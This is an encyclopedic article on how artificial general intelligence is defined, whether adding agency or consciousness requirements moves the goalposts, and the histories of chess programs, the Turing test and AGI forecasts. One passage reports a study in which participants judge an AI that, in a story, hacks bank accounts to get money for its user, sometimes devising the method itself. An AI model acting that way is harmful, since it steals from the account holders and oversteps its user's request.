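# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether requiring agency moves the goalposts

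## What AGI, agency and moving the goalposts mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do many kinds of task, usually judged against human ability. Narrow AI, its opposite, does well only in the area it was built for. A chess program that can beat every grandmaster may be unable to draft a letter, for example. The breadth of a system's ability is separate from its level of skill. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, gives the pocket calculator as an example of a machine that is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer written questions) were general but barely articulate.

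Some definitions of AGI require only breadth, while others also require that the system act on its own, set its own goals, or have conscious experience. The disagreement became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test. Anyone who objects that such a system only does what people tell it to do can expect to be accused of moving the goalposts by adding a requirement after machines had met the old ones.

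### No authority over the term

No institution can settle what AGI means. The nearest thing to an official definition is in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC. It defines AGI as a type of AI system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". A note adds that people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform every task a human can. A present-day chatbot very likely meets the first definition, but no machine yet meets the second. ISO/IEC standards are voluntary, so companies are free to define AGI differently.

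Legislators have not settled on a definition of AGI. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section's list of definitions does not include AGI. A related bill of July 2025, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow AI. In September 2026, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the new term keeps the old statutory meaning for now, and that only Congress can change that meaning.

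Researchers also don't agree on a test for AGI. The AGI Society lists well over a dozen proposals and concludes that none is generally accepted. They range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, to measures of how long a system can work unaided.

### Three senses of agency

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, and writers on AI use the word for at least three things.

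The weakest sense of agency is goal-directed action, which means choosing actions that bring about a goal, whoever supplied it. A chess program does this when it picks the move most likely to lead to checkmate, even though its programmers chose that goal.

Autonomy is a stronger property, which means carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. A planetary rover does this when it drives all day towards a point its controllers chose and finds its own way around the rocks.

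In its strongest sense, agency means forming goals that nobody assigned (self-set goals), as a child does when deciding to dam a stream.

These labels are not standard. ISO/IEC reserve "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goal or field of use without outside control, which is close to self-set goals, and call it "automation" when a system merely runs without human intervention. Two people can therefore both ask for an "autonomous" machine and want quite different ones. Three familiar cases come out differently under the three senses:

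| | Goal-directed action | Autonomy | Self-set goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering a question | Arguable | No | No |
| Coding agent with a week-long task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fox | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of those cells need defending. A chatbot changes nothing outside the conversation and stops after each reply, although fitting its words to the user's request resembles action towards a goal. A coding agent is a language model with the tools to write and run software. If told to move a company's billing system to a new programming language, it may decide to write a set of tests first. That is a new goal of a kind, but it exists only to serve the assigned one. A self-set goal would be a project that served no instruction, which most employers would consider a fault. Nobody told the fox to dig a den. Evolution arguably assigned it that goal through hunger and fear, but the same is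 true of people, so a test that ruled out the fox for this reason would also rule out humans and be of little use.

The fox has every kind of agency but nothing like human breadth, while the chatbot has the breadth but hardly any agency. Since a system can have one property and little of the other, a definition that requires both is stricter than one that requires only breadth. The middle column complicates this, because a week-long job is itself a kind of task, and one that people do all the time. Someone who requires autonomy can fairly say that they are still asking about breadth, since a system that can manage only short tasks is missing a large part of the human range. This argument is much harder to make for self-set goals.

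Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, drew similar distinctions and tested whether ordinary people respond to them. Participants read a story in which an AI gets money by hacking bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far the AI and its user had each caused the loss. When the user had dictated both the goal and the method, they rated the user 82 and the AI 62. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had thought of the hacking, they rated the AI 80 and the user 51. Having the AI come up with the goal as well made no measurable further difference (78 for the AI and 48 for the user). This is weak evidence about what people would call intelligent, because the questions were about blame for a crime, and no version varied how long the AI worked alone. It does suggest that an argument about "agency" can be about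 autonomy when the speakers believe it is about self-set goals.

### What the charge asserts

Accusing someone of moving the goalposts means claiming that they held a standard, that a machine met it, that they then changed the standard, and that they did so to avoid admitting that the machine had succeeded. Any of these four claims can be false while the others are true.

Deni Ellis Béchard accuses us of moving the goalposts in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Scientific American, November 2025). A friend had told him that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike. Béchard agrees, and writes that "the target we've set for AI intelligence has continually moved". People call this the AI effect, in which an ability stops counting as intelligence once machines have it. The word "we" is a problem because a whole field does not hold a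 standard the way a person does.

A long-standing disagreement about what counts as AGI can look like moving the goalposts. Suppose Ana has always said that breadth is enough for AGI, and Ben has always said that the machine must also work unsupervised. When a broad chatbot comes out, Ana says AGI is here and Ben says it isn't. Neither has changed their mind, but a newspaper that quoted Ana last year and quotes Ben this year will report that experts now want more.

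Several writers think much of the AGI dispute is of this sort. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests that competing definitions may be "answers to different questions posed in the same word". *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI already exists to people using different definitions "without marking the difference", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the disagreement over when it will arrive. They are probably right about much of the dispute. But someone who has changed their standard can also use the existing disagreement as an excuse, by claiming to have meant the stricter definition from the start.

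Standards can move down as well. Musser says the field used to redraw the line after each advance to keep machines on the far side of it, whereas the leading AI companies now try to erase it. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, a 2025 Science News article, describes a definition that has steadily narrowed. AGI once meant a machine that could do any human task, including car repair, then any task a person does at a computer, and lately only most of the "economically valuable" computer tasks. Each step benefits a company that has promised AGI. The article is thin evidence for this shift, since it names nobody who held the wide definition first and a narrow one later. It also dates the term to the middle of the 20th century, but the first known use is from 1997.

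### When a change of definition is legitimate

Changing a definition is often good practice. Everyday speech once counted whales as fish because they live in the sea. Zoologists made gills a requirement because they wanted a class of animals about which they could state general truths, not because they wanted to exclude whales.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement "explication", in which a more exact concept takes the place of a vague one for some purpose. AGI researcher Pei Wang quotes Carnap's four requirements in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, and it should have exact rules of use. It should also be fruitful, meaning that people can state many general laws or theorems with it, and as simple as the other three requirements allow. Carnap allowed "considerable differences" between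 the two concepts, so a careful definition of AGI may exclude systems that the loose one included, or the reverse.

The requirements are in tension with each other, and they do not lead to a single definition. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applies a version of them and defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Chen (2026) starts from the same four requirements, examines six existing definitions, including adaptation to an environment, and aims to propose a different, universal one.

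Part of the reason is that a definition of AGI contains value judgements. Philosophers call intelligence a thick concept because calling behaviour intelligent both describes and praises it. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that AGI is a thick concept too, and they identify the judgements in particular definitions. Defining AGI by economically valuable work, as OpenAI does, treats other work as worth less. Leaving out physical tasks ranks mental work above manual work, and looking only at results assumes from the start that consciousness doesn't matter. They see these as choices on which people may reasonably differ, not as flaws, but object that authors present them as technical choices.

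*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* describes a tension between building a high-performance tool and recreating the human mind. Agency includes setting one's own goals, which someone who wants the tool will see as a defect and someone who wants the mind may see as most of the point. Test scores won't resolve this disagreement.

W. B. Gallie, another philosopher, had a name for words of this kind. Essentially contested concepts are terms, mostly from politics, art and morals, whose use involves a value judgement, so that competent speakers go on disagreeing however much evidence comes in. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies the idea to AGI, with a reservation: Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared model of the thing in dispute, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the rivals over AGI have one. (The human mind is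 the obvious candidate.)

In the same work, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against six positions on what AGI is. The claim held under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on a ladder of capability levels, on psychological test batteries or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under the economic definition, because evidence that machines were replacing workers was lacking, and the last position rejects yes-or-no verdicts. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may not hold up if someone else repeats the exercise. Even so, evidence can only settle whether a system meets a given definition, not which definition to use.

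A person who still denies that a machine is AGI after it has passed a test may therefore be acting in good faith. But disagreement over the concept does not excuse every requirement added later.

### Four questions for each case

Whether somebody moved the goalposts is a question about conduct, and one can often answer it without knowing which definition is best. Four things are worth asking:

1. Was the requirement on record before a machine met the earlier standard?
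2. Did the same people hold both standards?
3. Is there a reason for the requirement that does not depend on the result?
4. Can anyone tell from the new standard what would satisfy it?

The written record is the best evidence available, but the absence of a requirement from it is weaker evidence than it seems, because people leave out what they take for granted. In 1995, everyone who could discuss science fluently could also remember what happened the week before, so listing memory as a separate condition would have been odd. A requirement like that can be written down for the first time long after people began to assume it.

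It matters who offers the reasons for a criterion. A firm that profits from a verdict may still have a sound criterion, as Aguilera Briones grants, but its word alone deserves less trust, just as a safety standard is suspect when the regulated company wrote it. If nobody could ever show that a machine had met a standard, the people who hold that standard would never have to concede. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* objects that few of the many definitions of AGI have much operational content, meaning that few come with a test.

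In a hypothetical case, Marta, who runs a cooking school, writes in 2015 that a machine will be a real cook once it can make any dish in a standard recipe book and diners cannot tell its food from a human cook's. When a robot does this in 2024, she says that a real cook must also run a kitchen for a week without instructions from anyone.

Marta did not mention running a kitchen in anything she wrote before 2024. Her colleague Osei asked for exactly that in a 2012 article and has never asked for anything else, so Osei has not moved the goalposts. Marta did change her standard, late but for a good reason. She points out that fish runs out and ovens break, and a cook who stops at every surprise needs a second cook standing by. That was just as true in 2015, and would be true even if the robot had burnt every dish. She also proposes a test in which the robot works seven days of service without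 human instructions and has no more plates sent back than her own graduates do. She should still plainly admit to the makers that they met the standard she published earlier. If she doesn't, or if her new standard had been only "a feeling for food", it would be fair to say she moved the goalposts.

Now suppose the manufacturer told investors in 2015 that its robot would run a kitchen, but says in 2024 that "cook" only ever meant following recipes. The old prospectus shows that there was an earlier standard and that the manufacturer itself held it. The recipe test is clear, but that doesn't justify the change, since the manufacturer prefers it only because the robot has already passed.

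## Whether people raise the standard after machines meet it

Complaints that people raise the standard whenever a machine meets it are older than the term AGI, and many of them come from AI researchers. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that this wasn't thinking. She also noticed an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI programs once they work, leaving AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved.

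The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the best-known remark on the subject around 1970. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". On the *CV* page of his website, Tesler gives the wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version is a joke about the name of a research field, but Tesler was criticizing how people think about intelligence. He thought that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and so conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

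Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who attributed the shifting standard to lost mystery: "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical". The column gives the example of handwriting recognition. Once it became a useful product, people decided that it had never been AI.

Calling a postcode reader "software" instead of AI does not by itself raise the standard for intelligence. Someone has raised the standard only if they once said that reading postcodes would show intelligence and now deny it. According to Prospect, researchers themselves had been abandoning the term AI since the late 1980s in favour of narrower names such as "neural networks". Because AI researchers feel cheated of credit, they are likely to remember the critics who changed their minds better than the ones who never did. Testing the accusation that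 critics raised the standard requires a named person and a dated statement, and the history of chess has examples with both.

### Chess

Early AI researchers took chess seriously as a sign of intelligence because strong human players seem to need judgement, planning and imagination. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He then built a program with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw that imitated how grandmasters play. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's dates the program to 1959 and reports that it took more than an hour over each move. If such a program had won the title, its makers could have claimed to understand something about human thought.

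Hofstadter made a bolder prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that no program that was only a chess player would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have "general intelligence", and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside the system one is working in, and that a program with that ability would not stay confined to a chessboard. He warned that these were personal opinions, which might change as AI developed.

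IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996 but lost the match. In May 1997 it beat him in a six-game match. It won mainly by searching. It worked out its possible moves, the replies to each, its answers to those replies and so on, then used a formula to score the position at the end of each line. It chose the move that left it best off if the opponent replied as well as possible. The Washington Examiner reports that it searched 200 million of these steps a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. That is still a tiny fraction of the 10^120 games that, according to Dr. Dobb's, a program would have to examine to play perfectly, so Deep Blue also had to discard useless lines and rely on its scoring.

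Hofstadter's change of mind concerned chess rather than general intelligence. In 1979 he ranked chess with music and literature as a creative pursuit. In 1996, before Deep Blue had won a match, he admitted his mistake in a New York Times report that ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings, and he ranked chess below music and literature because they "require a soul". In 2007 he said that Deep Blue had no intelligence at all, and that he would not have expected so boring a design to beat the champion. In a 2013 profile, Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said that Deep Blue revealed nothing about how people play chess.

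Hofstadter gave up a belief about chess, not his standard for general intelligence, though his change of mind looks like a clear case of the AI effect and he had himself published Tesler's remark. He had expected a champion program to be generally intelligent because he thought nothing less could win. In 1979 he had described a program that could turn from chess to poetry, and Deep Blue clearly didn't fit that description when it played in 1997. Winning at chess turned out to be a poor proxy (an easily observed stand-in) for the general intelligence he cared about.

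People can abuse the reply that chess was only a proxy. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* argues that Deep Blue shows chess doesn't require a mind, just as a calculator shows that arithmetic doesn't. This argument works only if we already know that the machine has no mind. The same reasoning would let someone dismiss any machine's success, even at composing symphonies or running a company.

A better argument needs evidence about the machine beyond the fact that it is a machine. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, offered some after the 1996 match. His *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* points out that Deep Blue could not have answered "What is checkmate?" or said whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. A different machine could have answered both questions, so they give a machine a fair chance to pass.

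Davis was less fair about the match. He took Kasparov's victory as proof that Hofstadter was "profoundly right" about stepping outside the game, since Kasparov had found and exploited the machine's weaknesses. But he added that the essential point would still stand if a later program overcame this ability, as one did the next year. Kasparov's win was weak proof of the idea if a loss would not have counted against it.

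John McCarthy, who gave the field of AI its name, objected to the methods used in computer chess. In a review hosted on the SWI-Prolog website, he recalls the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod saying in 1965 that chess was the "Drosophila" of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study heredity because it breeds fast and is easy to study. McCarthy thought computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing. There would have been some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He argued that programmers had left out features of human play that machines would need for harder problems, and had compensated with computing power. He thought a win that took millions of times as much computation as a human player needs showed how little anyone understood about intelligence.

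Many people did not downgrade chess as a test of intelligence once machines could play it well. Simon had also wrongly expected winning programs to be selective, and had not foreseen the role of brute force, but he still said in 1996 that "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking". Kasparov, in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, described one of its pawn moves as "a wonderful and extremely human move". The philosopher John Searle disagreed, comparing Deep Blue to his pocket calculator and saying that human intelligence requires consciousness. He had been arguing against thinking machines since 1980, so he wasn't changing his standard either.

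People did propose new tests, however. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that machines able to play formidable chess would forever remain science fiction. The article adds that after such machines arrived, Selmer Bringsjord argued that the true test was the ability to create, for example by writing fiction. That requirement dates back to at least 1950, when Alan Turing discussed Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can never originate anything. Asked about chess in 1996, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo wondered what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested the board game Go. The program AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go between 2015 and 2017.

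Hofstadter can be faulted for replacing chess with "soul", a word that doesn't specify what a machine would have to do. But he also said he would feel it was "a terrible thing" if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level, which at least describes something that could happen. He hasn't insisted on human superiority since. In a 2023 interview, reproduced in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he feared that humanity would become a small phenomenon next to something "far more intelligent", and said he thought about it every day and found it terrifying.

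### The Turing test

Defenders of the sceptics can't dismiss the Turing test as easily as they can dismiss chess. A judge may raise any subject in conversation, so a machine can't pass by being good at one narrow thing. Turing proposed the test in 1950 because he considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss. In the same paper he answered the objection that a machine might pass without being conscious. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

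Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported a version of the test in their 2025 paper *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

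Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own statements back into questions. It fooled the interrogators 23% of the time. Sceptics can fairly conclude that some judges were not very demanding, but the result also shows how far ahead GPT-4.5 was.

In the study, GPT-4.5 scored 73% when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, and 36% when its instructions didn't include a character. Adding a character can't have doubled the model's intelligence, so a good part of what the test measured was the ability to play one. A very knowledgeable machine that writes like an encyclopedia will fail unless it hides some of its ability.

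Machines have therefore passed by Turing's numbers, and anyone who took his prediction as their standard should admit it. Béchard, in the Scientific American article that accuses us of moving the goalposts, writes that the achievement "barely made the news" and explains that people had already raised the standard by then.

Another explanation is that many specialists had given up on the test long before GPT-4.5. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass just by looking up a stored reply for every possible turn in a conversation. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1995 that the test was harming AI research. In 2014 a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced a third of the judges at a London event that it was human, largely because they excused odd answers from a foreign child.

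People who said in 2025 that a five-minute Turing test was too short were repeating an older demand. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and the rules they agreed on call for two-hour interviews.

Some people surely treated the Turing test as the standard, then lost interest in it once a machine passed. Popular accounts called it the benchmark for decades, and a newspaper that did so should have reported prominently that a machine had passed. But Béchard doesn't name anyone who changed their mind this way.

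### An experiment on the AI effect

Psychologists have tested whether news about AI changes what people value. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, became interested in the question when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. They noticed that people discussing it sounded defensive and soon turned to what AI couldn't yet do. Their paper *The AI Effect* (2023) reports five studies with 5,111 participants in all.

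The researchers began with a list of 20 human attributes, which appears in full in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023). They classed ten as shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and the other ten as distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, having desires and feeling love. A survey of 200 people supported this division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but by a small margin on the shared attributes and a large one on the distinctive ones.

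In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable qualities of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Both articles were about something impressive that isn't human, so admiration for the subject can't explain the difference.

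The later studies dealt with other explanations. One tested whether the effect came from describing something nonhuman as if it were a person. Another considered whether participants had guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. In the last study, the researchers left out the article and told people only that AI was improving. That was enough to produce what Monin calls a "bump" in the importance of the distinctive attributes.

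The shared attributes did not lose importance, although Santoro and Monin had predicted they would. People who had read that machines were good at logic still considered logic just as essential to being human. This doesn't fit the usual description of the AI effect, since participants gave more weight to the abilities machines still lacked without giving less to the shared ones.

The researchers asked what is essential to being human, so their experiment is not evidence about definitions of AGI. A person can consider love essential to being human without thinking that an intelligent machine needs it. They also did not ask AI researchers for a definition before and after an advance. They compared two groups of readers shortly after a single article, so the result does not show whether the change would last.

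The experiment still overlaps somewhat with the AGI debate. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin list desires among the attributes that gained importance, and a machine with its own desires would come close to having self-set goals. This gives some reason to suspect that news of AI progress makes a demand for such goals feel more natural to the public. The experiment can't discredit the demand, because people can have both a bad motive and a good argument for it.

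The results may also be out of date. Participants read the articles in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened. Monin guessed in 2023 that the effect was growing. Anyone repeating the study today would first have to redo the survey of which traits people think humans share with machines, since chatbots that joke and keep up a consistent manner may have added humour and personality to the list.

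### Standards fixed in writing

Writing the standard down and leaving it unchanged is one way to find out whether machines are getting closer to it or people keep raising it. The forecasting site Metaculus, where volunteers estimate when events will happen, does this with two questions about AGI, one on the date of the first "weakly general" AI and the other on the date of the first "general" AI. Each question has four conditions, and a single system has to meet all four.

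| Question | Condition | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | The contest lapsed after 2019 |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on Winograd schemas (short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) | Models trained for the task passed 90% by 2022 |
| Weakly general | Beat 75% of students in SAT mathematics, working from images, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data | GPT-4 beat about 89% in 2023, but its training data is secret |
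| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | A specialised program, Go-Explore, managed it with far more play |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio against judges trying to expose it | The 2025 study allowed five minutes of text |
| General | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions | Needs a robot as well as a language model |
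| General | Average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Averages have passed 90% since 2024 |
| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Developers have largely moved on to other tests |

The forecast dates have moved much closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, says that forecasts under criteria like these went from 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median date of August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. If the forecasters had made the goal harder with every advance, the dates should have stayed roughly as far off.

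The weaker question's median, however, has moved later even though the models have improved enormously. It was around 2026 after GPT-4 came out in 2023, and is now about two years later. The wording is probably the reason. The Turing test condition refers to a contest that no longer takes place, nobody outside a company can count the SAT papers in its training data, and laboratories have little financial reason to test their models on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Forecasters now have to guess whether anyone will run the tests, as well as whether a machine could pass them.

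A fixed standard also preserves its errors. When Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of MMLU questions in 2024, they found errors in more than half of those on virology. A machine that knew the subject perfectly could therefore score below 75% because the answer key was wrong. Correcting the key would change the standard, but nobody could reasonably object. Test-makers can also publish a harder version and leave the old results unchanged, as they did with the ARC-AGI puzzles.

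AI Impacts, a research group, has kept its definition vaguer and so avoided most of these problems. Since 2016 it has asked published AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks them to consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The definition was the same in all three, so the 2023 respondents thought machines were closer to meeting it. But no machine has met it yet, and we can't tell from the surveys how the same researchers would react if one did.

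Keeping the words the same doesn't guarantee that people understand them the same way. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to carry out every occupation, which should come no later than the ability to do every task. The median answer in 2023 was 2116, down from 2164 the year before but still 69 years after the date for every task. The survey tells respondents to think about feasibility for occupations too, so the gap can't come from economic deployment, which the RAND report (mostly drafted by language models under human direction) says full automation also requires. Most of the gap must come from what people picture when they read "task" or "occupation".

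## Consciousness as a requirement, from Turing and Searle to 2026

Machines can win at chess, pass for human in conversation and score well in exams. Some people hold that however capable a machine is, it isn't intelligent unless it is also conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that machine. This requirement is older than the term "artificial intelligence".

### Jefferson's demand and Turing's reply

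In a 1949 lecture, the British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto out of its own thoughts and feelings, and not "by the chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that it had written the work. Jefferson said it must feel pleasure at success and grief when a valve fused, and he dismissed merely signalling such feelings as "an easy contrivance".

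Turing (1950) quoted this passage in the paper that introduced the imitation game, and replied that the same argument applies to people. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Anyone who accepted this would have to be a solipsist, who credits nobody else with a mind. In practice people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing's test in effect applies the same convention to machines.

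Turing then imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call such answers an easy contrivance. He expected that most supporters of the argument from consciousness would give it up rather than become solipsists.

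He was wrong about that, because chatbots now answer questions of this kind with ease, and plenty of people deny that they think without doubting that their neighbours do. This position is consistent, because we have more evidence about a neighbour than conversation. Each of us knows from our own case that a human brain can produce experience, and the neighbour has a human brain too. A chatbot doesn't, and it learned to write about grief from a vast amount of text by people who had felt it, so its fluency is weaker evidence of feeling. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot feels anything, though it falls well short of proof.

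In the same paper, Turing discussed critics who grant that machines can do many things but insist that no machine will ever, for example, have a sense of humour, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He suspected that many of these objections were the argument from consciousness in disguise, because explaining how a machine might do one of these things rarely impressed the critic, who thought any mechanical method "really rather base". Rodney Brooks later made much the same complaint, that abilities stop seeming magical once they are explained.

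### Searle and the Chinese room

John Searle made a more careful argument against a claim that AI researchers were making themselves. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he named this claim "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*). Weak AI treats the computer as a useful tool for studying minds. In a later article, quoted in course notes from the MIT Open Learning Library, Searle wrote that a fair number of AI researchers believed they were "literally creating minds".

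Searle asks us to imagine that he is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and can't even tell it from Japanese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese characters. Searle has a rulebook in English that tells him which characters to pass back, and it identifies them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers read like those of a native speaker. The argument then goes as follows:

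1. A computer program consists of rules for manipulating symbols by their form, without regard to what they mean.
2. Searle follows such rules perfectly and still understands no Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that Searle lacks.
4. Running a program is therefore never enough, by itself, for understanding.

The man in the room lacks intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way thoughts are about things. To him, the character for "rice" isn't about rice or anything else. Searle later tied intentionality to consciousness by arguing that only a being capable of conscious states can mean anything.

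The best-known objection is the systems reply. Searle is only one part of the room, and we wouldn't expect a single part of a computer to understand Chinese. The whole system, made up of Searle, the rulebook and the paper he works on, might understand it even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

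This answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, then nothing going on inside him does either. A defender of the systems reply will deny that, because the memorised program might amount to a second mind that shares his brain and has knowledge he can't reach. That sounds absurd, but so does memorising the program. A person who worked through a language model with a hundred billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) at one multiplication a second would need over 3,000 years to produce each word. We may feel sure that nothing in the room understands because we picture a clerk with a thick manual. Neither side can show that the other's intuition is mistaken, and philosophers still disagree about the argument.

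Searle thought that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine, and he wrote that "only a machine could think". In his view, an artificial mind would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, meaning whatever in the brain produces thought, and not just run a program. He also set no limit on what computers can do. He stipulated that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so a machine that could do every job a human does would be consistent with his argument.

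### "Strong AI" without the mind

Many people now use the term "strong AI" differently from Searle. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil used it for machines that match or exceed human intelligence. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig note in the 2020 edition of their standard AI textbook that the meaning had shifted towards "human-level" or "general" AI, which can solve a wide variety of problems as well as a person can. The name probably encouraged the change, because "strong" and "weak" sound like grades of ability, whereas Searle used them to distinguish two claims about what a computer program is.

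Dropping the claim about minds made the standard easier to meet, but no machine was close to human-level ability in 2005, so there was no success to protect or deny. The change does cause confusion, because someone who announces that strong AI has arrived may only mean that a machine scored well on a test, while the audience thinks a machine has become conscious.

### Who still requires it

The physicist Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that computation alone can't produce intelligence. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he held that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires awareness. His main argument builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose thinks mathematicians can see that such a statement is true even though a machine bound by the rules can't prove it,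 so their understanding must be something other than rule-following. Turing had already answered an earlier version of this argument. He agreed that every particular machine has limits of this kind, but objected that people had merely asserted that the human intellect has none. To see that the unprovable statement is true, a mathematician must also know that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about any rules that may underlie their own reasoning.

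Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, objected in 2026 to a Nature article that judged current models generally intelligent because of what they can do. He argued that behaviour is evidence of intelligence, not intelligence itself. A high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, but you can get the same reading by holding the thermometer against a lamp. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which answers with stored replies, supports Feser's point, since hardly anyone would call it intelligent however well it talked.

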